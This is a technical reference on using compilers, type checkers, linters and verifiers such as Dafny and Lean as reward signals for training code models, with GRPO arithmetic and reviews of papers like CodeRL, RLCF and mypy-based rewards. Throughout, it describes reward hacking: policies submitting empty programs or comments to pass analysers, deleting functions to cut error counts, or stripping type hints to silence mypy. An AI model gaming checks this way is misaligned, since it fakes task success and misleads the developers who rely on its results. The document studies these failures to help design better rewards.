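# Compilers, type checkers and formal verifiers as reward signals for code models, and the automatic penalising of unnecessary code

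## What do compilers, type checkers and verifiers report, and how can a report train a model?

A code model is a language model that writes or edits programs. Developers usually train one in two broad stages. The model first learns to imitate existing text and code. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, it produces programs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of programs that received higher rewards. Code has an unusually good supply of reward sources because programmers have spent decades building software that inspects other software.

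Compilers, type checkers, linters, program verifiers and proof assistants, all called *checkers* here, take in a program and return a report. A checker's *verdict* is its overall result, pass or fail. Its *diagnostics* are the individual errors and warnings, each with a kind and a place in the file. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards in use into those that come from deterministic tools, those that measure similarity to a reference answer, and those that come from a learned scoring model. Checkers are deterministic tools, and much of their appeal is that their verdicts don't depend on another model's judgement.

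Each tool checks only part of what people want from a program. Code can compile but fail its tests, or do its job but leave a security hole. It can also pass every check while containing unnecessary lines, because the result is the same with or without them. Most experiments on these problems date from 2025 and 2026, and many are reported in preprints on small and mid-sized open models.

### One function, six checkers

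Here is a Python function that returns the absolute value of a whole number.

```python
def absolute(x: int) -> int:
    if x < 0:
        return -x
    else:
        return x
```

Before a program can run, a parser (the front end of every compiler and interpreter) checks that its text is well formed. If the colon after `x < 0` is deleted, the parser reports a syntax error at that line. Other checkers also tend to stop at syntax errors. In an example from Linode's *Use Mypy for Python Static Type Checking*, a malformed print statement produces one error and a note that errors "prevented further checking". Compilers for languages such as Java or Rust also check types, while Python relies on separate tools for this.

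One of those tools is mypy, a static type checker, which looks for misused values without running the program. The labels `x: int` and `-> int` are type hints, which don't affect how the function runs. If another line calls `absolute("3")`, mypy reports that the argument has type "str" where the function expects "int". Mypy's *Getting started* page shows a similar error for a greeting function that receives a number. But mypy reports no error in a version that returns `x` in both branches, because `x` is an integer either way. By default, it also skips functions that have no type hints, and Mintlify's copy of the mypy guide shows a file with a bug in which mypy reports no errors for this reason.

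A linter compares code with a list of known bad patterns. Pylint, a linter for Python, looks for errors, departures from a coding standard and "code smells", which are patterns that often accompany problems. It too works without running the code, and it gives the code an overall score. One of its built-in checks flags an unnecessary `else` after a `return`, like the one in `absolute`. That `else` is harmless, and Pylint's manual warns that the tool may flag choices the programmer made on purpose.

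Tests run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose three tests check that 3 gives 3, 0 gives 0, and −2 gives 2. Unlike the earlier checks, these directly test what the function computes, but only for three inputs. A function that returned 2 for every negative number but was otherwise correct would pass. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this gap as their reason for using verifiers instead of tests.

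An automatic verifier covers all inputs at once. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in, and its introductory guide happens to use the same function, which can be written like this:

```dafny
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures (y == x || y == -x) && 0 <= y
{
  if x < 0 { y := -x; } else { y := x; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. This one is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the method returns. A precondition, written with the keyword `requires`, must hold whenever the method is called. From the code and the specification, the verifier derives *proof obligations*, the logical claims it must prove before it accepts the program. For the negative branch of `Abs`, the claim is that if x is below zero, then −x is at least zero and equals either x or −x. The other branch yields a similar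 claim about x. Dafny passes these claims to an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks logical formulas about arithmetic, arrays and the like. Both claims hold for every integer, so Dafny verifies `Abs`. Dafny also proves that the code has no runtime errors, such as a division by zero or an index outside an array, and that it terminates (except in loops that the programmer has marked as allowed to run forever).

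Loops make this harder. Ma and colleagues give the example of `Find`, which goes through an array looking for a value `x`. The solver cannot step through a loop that may run any number of times, so the programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. In `Find`, the invariant is that no element before the current position equals `x`. An invariant is a *proof annotation*, text that helps the verifier but does not change the program's behaviour. Without the annotations, the search still works, but the verifier can no longer prove that it does.

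In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user supplies the proof as well as the claim.

```lean
def absolute (x : Int) : Int := if x < 0 then -x else x

theorem absolute_nonneg (x : Int) : 0 ≤ absolute x := by
  unfold absolute
  split <;> omega
```

The lines after `by` invoke tactics, which are small programs that construct a proof. These tactics split the claim into two cases and prove each by arithmetic. Lean's kernel, a minimal program that only checks finished proofs, then accepts or rejects the result. A bug in a tactic can make an attempt fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

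The kernel accepts proofs from stated assumptions, so the assumptions need checking too. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean's reference manual notes that the editor still shows check marks beside a theorem when the missing proof is in a lemma it depends on. The command `#print axioms` reveals the omission. The manual also distinguishes the validity of a proof from the meaning of the theorem. `absolute_nonneg`, for instance, would be true even of a function that always returned zero. Anyone who relies on the proof must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code and, if they run the compiled function, the compiler.

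### When the verdict is wrong

The following table shows what the checkers report for five versions of the function. The two Dafny columns differ only in the specification, which is the full postcondition above in one and just `0 <= y` in the other.

| Version of the function | Parser | Type checker | Three tests | Dafny, `0 <= y` only | Dafny, full postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
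| Syntax error | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Returns the number as text | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Always returns 0 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Returns 2 for every negative number | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

(Pylint would warn about the version that always returns 0, though more or less by luck: the function never uses its argument.)

A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a program that does not do the task, and a *false rejection* when it fails a program that does. Every "pass" in the last two rows is a false acceptance, although no checker malfunctioned. Dafny proved that the result is never negative, which was all the specification required. The model receives the same reward whether the fault lies in the checker or in the specification, so the difference hardly matters for training.

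Specifications can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) describes a search method whose postcondition no return value can satisfy when the two ends of the search range are adjacent. If a caller passes adjacent ends, Dafny assumes that this impossible postcondition holds after the call. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny can prove a plainly false assertion at the end of the calling method, and by default it gives no warning.

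False rejections have causes of their own. Take the weak specification again, `0 <= y`, with the correct code beneath it, and let another method call `Abs(3)` and assert that the result is 3. The assertion is true of the running program. Dafny rejects it anyway, because it reasons about a call from the specification of the method and ignores the body. More generally, the Dafny guide traces verification errors either to code that conflicts with its specification or to a prover too weak to find the proof, and it concedes that telling these apart can be difficult. So a pass from a verifier is strong evidence, relative to the specification, while a fail is ambiguous. Tests reject good code when they insist on a detail that the task left open. (Timeouts and flaky tests add further noise.)

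The term "false positive" is ambiguous here. In Pylint's terminology a positive is a warning, so a false positive is a false rejection, but a reader who thinks of a positive as a reward would take it to mean a false acceptance.

### From a verdict to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. This literature often uses a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. PPO, an earlier standard method, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO drops that network and compares the policy's answers with one another.

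The trainer samples a group of G answers to the same task. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, while Ma and colleagues used four or eight. A checker gives each answer a reward r. The trainer then computes each answer's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Finally, the update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word), and many versions also penalise drift from a reference model.

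If two of four programs pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If only one program passed, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing program would get an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing program about −0.58.

Two features of this arithmetic matter for code. First, every token in an answer receives the answer's advantage, so a pointless line in a passing program gets the same upward push as the lines that made it pass. Second, the formula discards the scale of the rewards. If a designer gives 0.2 to a program that compiles but fails its tests, and a group scores 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, then the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1 and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1, −1. The push towards code that only compiles is therefore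 as strong as the push towards code that passes in the example above.

If all four programs fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is the extreme case of a general rule. Suppose k of G answers pass. The mean is k/G, and the standard deviation works out as

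$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Each pass then has advantage (G−k)/(Gσ) and each fail has −k/(Gσ). Averaged over the group, the update equals σ times a difference: the average direction that makes the passing answers more likely, minus the average direction that makes the failing ones more likely. With eight answers, the scaling factor σ is 0.5 when four pass, about 0.33 when one passes, and zero when all pass or all fail.

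Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. For a task it solves 5% of the time, that is about 66% with eight answers. Across the problems of Big-Math, a large mathematics collection, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) filtered out 60.7% of its groups in one training run, also on mathematics, because they were unanimous. That run followed *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. The filter keeps unanimous groups from diluting updates, but it doesn't help the policy learn from a task it never solves. Ma and colleagues found that nearly every attempt fails when a base model has to write a program together with its proof, so they give partial credit for the proof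 obligations that a failed attempt satisfies.

The division by the standard deviation (σ) is disputed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it inflates advantages in groups where nearly all samples get the same result. If only one of eight samples passes, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for a pass in an evenly split group. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so its updates scale with σ² instead of σ. This gives relatively less weight to the hardest and easiest tasks, where nearly all samples fail or nearly all pass.

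### Filter, guide or reward

Developers also use checkers without rewards. They can *filter training data* by generating many programs, keeping those that pass, and training a model to imitate them. A false acceptance then adds one bad example to the training data. They can also *guide a model while it answers*, by letting it read the diagnostics and try again, or by using verdicts to choose among candidates. This does not change the model's weights, so a false acceptance spoils only one answer. Ma and colleagues find that language models and verifiers are almost always combined in this second way.

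The rest of this reference covers the *training reward*, where training repeatedly uses the verdict to update the model's weights. If some kind of wrong program reliably passes, every mixed group that contains one pushes the policy towards writing more of them. False acceptances then lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A single system can combine this use with others. Ma and colleagues let the policy consult the verifier for up to 20 turns within one training episode and then reward it for the best program it submitted.

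*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives a simpler example. The policy wrote eight Dafny programs for each task, and the reward came in stages, with partial credit for a program that built but did not verify. The average reward rose quickly, but Tan cautions that the rise does not by itself establish any improvement in verification. Under this staged reward, a policy can raise its average just by writing more programs that build.

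## How are compiler and type errors turned into a reward?

The simplest method scores each program by how far it gets before it fails. Tan's staged reward for Dafny programs works this way, and so did experiments on ordinary code several years earlier. Later designs use more of the checker's report, such as the location of the first error, the number of diagnostics, or the change in that number after each edit.

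### Grading programs by how far they get

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, on programming problems from the APPS benchmark. The trainer ran every sampled program against the problem's unit tests and gave it one of four scores.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Compile error | −1.0 |
| Runtime error | −0.6 |
| Runs, but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
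| Passes all tests | +1.0 |

The reward values are heuristic, but their spacing has a purpose. Rewards for different kinds of failure differ by at most 0.7, while a pass earns 1.3 more than the highest-scoring failure.

Raw scores like these can make training unstable because the updates vary so much between batches. Le and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, the score of the program the model writes by always picking its most probable next token. Suppose the baseline program doesn't compile (−1.0) and a sampled program runs but fails a test (−0.3). The sample then scores +0.7, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. If the baseline program had passed (+1.0), the same sample would have scored −1.3. GRPO's comparison with the group mean has much the same effect. Graded failures let a weak model learn from tasks it can't yet solve, but they also lead training to reinforce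 wrong programs.

One score for a whole program is also coarse, because a single stray space can break a program whose other tokens are all fine. CodeRL trained a smaller model, called a critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. For each token, the critic estimated the probability of the outcome that actually occurred, and the trainer weighted the token's update by that estimate. Credit within a program was therefore divided using the critic's estimates, not information from the compiler. The trained model solved a little over 2% of APPS problems at the first attempt. RLTF, a system from 2023, used the messages and locations of errors from the compiler to make the feedback finer, according to *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025).

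PPOCoder, the system that Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept CodeRL's four levels for tasks with tests. For tasks without tests it gave +1 to a program that compiled and −1 to one that didn't. It then added two measures of similarity to a reference solution. The first compares syntax trees, which represent a program as nested statements and expressions, and gives the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the generated program. The second compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others, and gives the share of the reference's links that the generated program reproduces. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward is a plain sum:

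$$R = R_{\text{compiler}} + R_{\text{tree}} + R_{\text{flow}} - \beta R_{\text{drift}}$$

The similarity terms provide a training signal even when every sample fails, but they also reward imitation and can score a faulty copy of the reference above a correct program. Ignoring the drift penalty, a program that fails a test but reproduces 90% of the reference's subtrees and data flow earns −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.5. A program that passes every test with a different algorithm, and matches the reference by only 20% on each measure, earns 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

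In one experiment, a 220-million-parameter model had to fill in the last 25 tokens of Python functions. Training with PPOCoder raised the share of completions that compiled from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share that exactly matched the original code went from 42.61% to 42.63%. Shojaee and colleagues take the steady match rate as a sign that the model had not simply learned to write trivial code. That seems fair, but nearly doubling the compilation rate also produced almost no additional exact matches. A completion can differ from the original and still be right, but the task had no tests, so it is unknown how many of the newly compiling completions worked.

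CodeRL and PPOCoder are now dated, but researchers still reward code in stages. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewards for separate stages, starting with one for answers that contain extractable code and another for code that parses.

### Cutting a program at its first error

A compiler's error report usually includes a location, and Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) used that location in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*. Their method, RLCF, needs no tests. In principle, it runs static analysis after every token and gives a negative reward as soon as an error appears. But most compilers can't process an unfinished program, so in practice the policy writes a whole Java method, the compiler checks it, and the trainer cuts the text off at the first error. The shortened text gets a reward of −1, and the text after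 the cut is not used in the update.

In their example, a line calls `append` on a variable called `content`, whose type has no such method. The compiler reports the error at the call, but the actual mistake may be the choice of method or the type that the policy gave `content` earlier. Either way, the mistake is almost certainly at or before the call, so the cut narrows down where it could be without having to identify the token that caused it.

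A program that compiles needs another score, because the compiler has no information about the task. Jain and colleagues trained a model with the compiler alone. When asked for a method that prints "bust" if three integers add up to at least 22 and "win" otherwise, the model wrote nonsense that passed every static check. A policy could also avoid errors by ending the program at once. The second component of the reward is therefore a discriminator, a model that receives the policy's program and a reference solution and estimates which one is the reference. Its score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the policy's program looks like the more plausible of the two. A policy trained against the discriminator alone wrote code that closely resembled the reference but contained obvious errors. In RLCF, only programs that compile reach the discriminator.

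Jain and colleagues trained CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, in several ways and compared the results on the Mostly Basic Java Problems benchmark. One version used CodeRL's algorithm with a reward for compilation only, without the second component.

| CodeGen, one attempt per problem | Compiles | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on Java | 60.68% | 4.54% |
| Ordinary imitation training on Java | 66.18% | 5.20% |
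| Reward for compiling only | 72.39% | 3.62% |
| RLCF | 71.82% | 5.08% |

Rewarding CodeGen only for compiling produced the most programs that compiled but the fewest that passed the tests. RLCF kept nearly all of the gain in compilation without lowering the pass rate. It did no better on the tests than ordinary imitation training, however, so it is hard to credit the compiler with any improvement in what CodeGen's programs do. The evidence for RLCF is stronger with CodeT5, where it raised the pass rate from 4.17% to 6.32%, compared with 4.68% for imitation training and 4.15% for the compile-only reward. All these pass rates are low and the differences between them are small, but the compile-only reward did not raise the first-attempt pass rate of either model.

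(RLCF also penalised unused variables at the place where the program declared them, which makes it an early case of an automatic penalty on unnecessary code.)

### Rewarding each step of an edit

A coding agent searches a repository, edits a file, reads the diagnostics and edits again, perhaps dozens of times. A single score at the end gives little guidance about which of those steps helped.

Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for every step. A language server is a background program that supplies a code editor with diagnostics, types and the locations of definitions. Zhang's implementation uses Pyright, a type checker and language server for Python. After each step t, it computes a *potential*, a single number for the state of the workspace:

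$$\Phi_t = -w_D D_t + w_S S_t + w_A A_t$$

Here D is the number of diagnostics. S, between 0 and 1, measures how ready a planned edit is to be applied safely, and A, also between 0 and 1, is the confidence that the agent's reference to a piece of code points to the right place. The w's are weights. The reward for the step is the change in potential, minus a penalty if a tool reported an error (E = 1), for instance because an edit conflicted with the current file:

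$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - w_E E_t$$

The discount γ is at most 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. In the worked examples, Zhang sets γ to 1 and uses weights of 0.5 for diagnostics, 0.4 for safety, 0.1 for confidence and 0.5 for tool errors.

Suppose a workspace starts with 7 diagnostics. For simplicity, assume that safety and confidence stay at zero and that no tool fails. The agent repairs four errors, then makes an edit that introduces two new ones, then repairs those.

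| Step | Diagnostics | Potential | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | −3.5 | |
| Repairs four errors | 3 | −1.5 | +2.0 |
| Introduces two errors | 5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Repairs them | 3 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

The total is +2.0, the same as after the agent's first repair, so adding errors and then fixing them earns nothing. If the reward counted only repairs and ignored new errors, the same episode would earn +3.0, and the agent could keep raising its reward by breaking and fixing the same line until the episode ended.

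The detour cancels out because each potential appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With γ = 1 and no tool errors, everything except the two ends disappears:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

This form of reward comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. They proved that adding γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at every step leaves the best policies unchanged for any function Φ, though it can speed up learning. The argument is the same with a discount. The extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ_T − Φ_0, and the starting potential Φ_0 is the same for every policy. If the process never ends, γᵀΦ_T shrinks to zero.

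Coding episodes end, so the final potential matters. If all 7 diagnostics are in one function that nothing else calls, the agent can delete the function without causing new errors. The count then falls to 0 and the agent earns +3.5, more than the +2.0 it would earn for repairing four of the seven. No single step looks like cheating, because the number of diagnostics did fall.

One remedy is to set the terminal potential to zero, however the episode ends. The honest agent's potential is −1.5, so raising it to zero in the last step adds 1.5 and brings its total shaping reward to 3.5. The deleting agent's potential is already zero, and its total is also 3.5. The shaping reward no longer favours either agent, so any difference in their total reward comes from the task reward.

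The other remedy keeps the formula and adds a reward for task success, such as passing the tests. Zhang recommends combining the step reward with a task reward where one exists, and describes the step reward as shaping, not a substitute for task success. With these weights, however, a genuine repair that passes the tests but leaves three harmless diagnostics earns 2.0 plus the task reward, while deletion earns 3.5, so the task reward must exceed 1.5 for the repair to earn more.

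In GRPO, all the answers in a group start from the same workspace, so they have the same starting potential. If the trainer adds up each episode's step rewards before comparing episodes, subtracting the group mean cancels this potential and leaves only the final count from the diagnostics term. If the terminal potential is fixed, the term contributes nothing. The step rewards are useful only to a method that gives different steps different advantages, which basic GRPO does not do.

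Two details of the proposal weaken its guarantee. First, the penalty for tool errors isn't a difference of potentials, and Zhang acknowledges that it may change which policy is best. An agent might, for example, learn to avoid difficult edits because they sometimes conflict. Second, diagnostics can be counted over a file, a range of lines or the whole workspace. Switching from the workspace to one clean file would make the count drop without fixing anything, so the formula sets the diagnostic reward to zero in any step that changes the scope. Read literally, this leaves a smaller loophole, because an agent can introduce errors without penalty in the same step as it changes the scope, then earn reward by fixing them. Keeping one scope for the whole episode, which the design permits, prevents this.

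Zhang proves that the reward is reproducible, and that it is never negative when every component improves or stays the same (with γ = 1), but reports no training run. The work therefore doesn't show whether an agent trained on this reward writes better code.

### Gates, sums and counts

Few published training runs include a separate type checker in the reward. Two from 2025 use mypy, both on small or mid-sized open models. Comparable runs with Pyright or the TypeScript compiler are hard to find. The two mypy experiments show that results depend heavily on implementation choices that can look minor.

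Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For tasks about maintainability, the quality score was 1 if mypy found no issues and 0 otherwise. The reward was a weighted average of this score and the share of unit tests that the program passed, or −1 if the code didn't run. An early version used only the quality score, on a set of security tasks, and the model learned to submit empty programs and comments, in which the analyser found no defects.

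Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined mypy with Pylint and several other analysers. Every issue has a severity, with a weight of 0.5 for information, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the sum of the weights of all issues, the quality score is

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

The full reward is 0.2 times a score for correct formatting, plus 0.3 times the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 times the quality score.

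Both rewards are weighted sums, in which a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. A *gate* makes one component a condition for the others. The next table compares a working program that has one medium issue with a program that has no issues but fails every test. The last row uses an illustrative gate that gives a program 1 plus its quality score if it passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise.

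| Reward | Passes all tests, one medium issue | No issues, fails all tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRL's levels | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robeyns and Aitchison | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gate on the tests | 1.29 | 0 |

With equal weights, the reward from Yao and colleagues gives the two programs the same score, and the one from Robeyns and Aitchison gives a higher score to the program that does not work. Training can still go well, because a policy can earn both components at once. With the second reward, two of three models improved in correctness, but the share of tests passed by the smallest, with a billion parameters, fell from 0.305 to 0.217. Masud and colleagues advise against weighted sums that let such proxies offset failed execution, though fixed sums are the common choice in the more than 50 papers they surveyed.

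A smaller weight for quality does not fully solve the problem, because GRPO discards the scale of the rewards. When every program in a group fails all its tests, only the quality component varies, and GRPO pushes the policy towards tidy but failing programs just as strongly with a weight of 0.01 as with 0.5. A gate gives all of these programs the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the group, which is probably better in this case.

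Which check makes a sensible gate depends on the language. A Java program with a type error doesn't compile and can't run, so RLCF loses nothing by ranking it below every program that compiles. In Python, a program that mypy rejects may still work. Gating on mypy would reject working code, so it makes more sense to gate on the tests and use the type checker to rank the programs that pass.

The reward also depends on how errors are counted. An all-or-nothing score is the same for one missing annotation as for ten serious errors, so a policy with ten errors gains nothing by fixing nine. The formula 1/(1+W) is graded but steep near zero. The first low-severity issue lowers the quality score from 1 to 0.5, while the eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. A plain count, as in Zhang's potential, gives the same credit for every repair.

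Error counts also favour short programs, since less code usually means fewer errors. Error density, the number of errors per line, is fairer to long programs but rewards unnecessary code. A program with four errors in 40 lines has 0.1 errors per line, and adding 40 error-free lines lowers that to 0.05.

Any count can also mislead when a syntax error stops the checker early. If the policy broke the syntax of a file with seven type errors, the count would fall from seven to one and the file would seem to have improved. The count is meaningful only if the file parses, so a syntax error should rank below any number of type errors, much as it does in CodeRL's levels.

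Strictness settings determine what counts as an error. Yao and colleagues show a temperature converter whose input the model had labelled as text and then multiplied like a number. Mypy reported the invalid arithmetic and a missing annotation for the return value. Under mypy's default settings, the policy could make the arithmetic errors disappear by removing the function's type hints. Strict settings prevent this by reporting missing hints as errors, but the policy can still silence the checker in other ways, as it can with linters. Strict settings also reduce the reward for working code that lacks type hints, even though the hints don't affect how it runs.

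In an existing repository, the designer must also decide whether to count all errors or only new ones. Suppose a file already has 40 unrelated low-severity issues. If the policy adds one more, the score 1/(1+W) falls from 0.0244 to 0.0238, far less than the effect of a failed test. If the score covers only new issues, the same mistake lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Counting everything also rewards the policy for fixing old errors unrelated to the task, which makes its edits larger than the task requires. Subtracting the old count from the new one doesn't prevent this, because each old error fixed would offset a new one. To count only new errors, the trainer has to match individual diagnostics before and after the edit, even when the edit has moved them to different lines.

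### Forbidding the error instead

Type errors can be prevented during generation instead of penalised afterwards. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) does this without any training. Whenever the model proposes a token, a program called a completion engine checks whether the code so far, including that token, could still be extended into a program without type errors. If it couldn't, the engine sets the token's probability to zero and the model samples another.

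Ordinary type checkers work only on finished programs, so the engine has to determine for itself whether a fragment can be continued to give the right type. In one example, a TypeScript program has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string. Without the engine, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The engine searches for a chain of operations that turns a number into a string, and finds that `.toString()` would work. It rules out `, 10)`, and the model then completes the program correctly.

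Mündler and colleagues tested six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. When the models wrote functions from descriptions or translated them from Python, the constraint cut compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Perfect syntax checking alone would have removed only 9.0% and 4.9%, since nearly all the errors were type errors. The engine covers only part of TypeScript, so they applied it only where a model's unconstrained program had failed to compile, to approximate full coverage. Generation took 39.1% longer on HumanEval and, coincidentally, also 52.1% longer on MBPP.

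The effect on working code was much smaller. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms when models wrote functions from descriptions, by 5.0% when they translated code, and by 37.0% when they repaired programs that didn't compile. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six at writing functions from descriptions, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. It had little to gain because only 17 of its 636 unconstrained programs failed to compile.

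If only 17 of a model's 636 programs fail to compile, at least 80% of groups of eight will contain no compile error, and a reward for compiling will give every program in those groups the same score. Such a reward therefore provides little training signal for strong models writing short functions in a popular language. It is more useful where compile errors are still common, as they were for the smaller models in these tests.

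Within the part of the language it covers, the constraint ensures that any finished program is well typed, whereas a reward only makes type errors less likely. But a reward can depend on whether the finished program passes its tests or leaves a declared variable unused, which no check on a fragment can settle. A reward can also favour one well-typed program over another, which the constraint can't do. Of the 21 programs by Qwen2.5 32B that compiled only after constrained resampling, six still did the wrong thing.

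A reward is also easier to build than the constraint, since it can use the existing checker. To build their constraint, Mündler and colleagues had to write more than 11,000 lines of code, which cover only a subset of a language whose own compiler has over 427,000. The constraint also slows down code generation every time it is used. A reward changes the model's weights, so the trained model doesn't need a checker when it writes code.

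A developer could use both by applying the constraint to the samples that the policy produces during training. If every program in a group is then well typed, they all receive the same type reward, so it doesn't affect the advantage, and which programs the update reinforces depends on their test results.

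## Does rewarding clean static-analysis reports give better code?

The compile-only rewards described above led to more programs that compiled, but hardly any more that worked. Linters and other static analysers, which inspect code without running it, report much more than compile errors, including unused variables, unreachable statements, tangled logic and insecure calls. A policy that learns to avoid these warnings might write correct programs more often, or write programs that are easier to read and maintain. The experiments differ in which of these outcomes they measure.

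### Linter scores and correct programs

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution* (the reward study mentioned earlier, which has also circulated as *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*), trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. A diffusion model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The training was otherwise a form of GRPO with ten programs per task. It used five rewards, each between 0 and 1:

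- **Format:** 1 if a script can extract code from the answer.
- **Syntax:** 1 if the code parses.
- **Pylint:** the linter's overall score, which runs from 0 to 10, divided by ten. Only code that parses can earn it.
- **Similarity:** how closely the tokens and syntax tree match a reference solution.
- **Tests:** the share of unit tests that the program passes.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set. A problem counts as solved only if all three sampled programs pass.

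| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Format + tests | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| Format + syntax + Pylint + tests | 54.1 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 3.9 |
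| All five | 53.9 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 11.1 |

DiffuCoder performed better when trained with Pylint alone as the reward than with the tests, even though Pylint receives no information about the task. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the training problems. Nearly every program failed the tests, so the test reward stayed close to zero and gave the policy little to learn from, while Pylint's graded score could still distinguish between failing programs. Skipping the tests also cut the time per training sample from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds.

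However, DiffuCoder probably didn't learn much from the content of Pylint's warnings. The format reward, which checks almost nothing, did nearly as well on HumanEval (65.2 against 67.1 for Pylint). Pylint was a better reward than the tests for DiffuCoder, but the tables don't show either model's scores before reinforcement learning, so Pylint may have improved the model or just damaged it less than the tests did.

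The results for combined rewards are harder to interpret. Adding the format reward to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 14.9 to 8.9 and raised Dream-Coder's from 3.6 to 8.7. With all five rewards, Dream-Coder reached 11.1. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards help a model that learns almost nothing from the tests but interfere with one that already learns from them.

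As the previous section showed, a weighted sum can score a tidy program above one that works better. This could mislead a model that was learning from its tests. But if every program fails, the test reward can't separate them, and preferring the tidier one at least gives the model something to learn from.

This explanation fits Dream-Coder, whose score with format and tests together (8.7) is close to its score with format alone (8.1). It doesn't account for DiffuCoder, which scored 14.0 with format alone and 14.9 with tests alone. If either reward had dominated the mixture, the combined score should have been around 14. The format reward also rose to nearly 1 for almost every program early in training, so under GRPO it should have had little effect after that.

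Chance may explain part of the pattern, because each run used a single random seed. Chance is less likely to explain the whole drop, because all five of DiffuCoder's mixtures scored between 8.4 and 10.8 on LiveCodeBench. But Dream-Coder scored 9.3 with rewards for format, syntax and tests, 3.9 with Pylint added, and 11.1 with similarity added as well. The results are a poor guide to designing a reward mixture, because the scores vary so much and the weights aren't stated.

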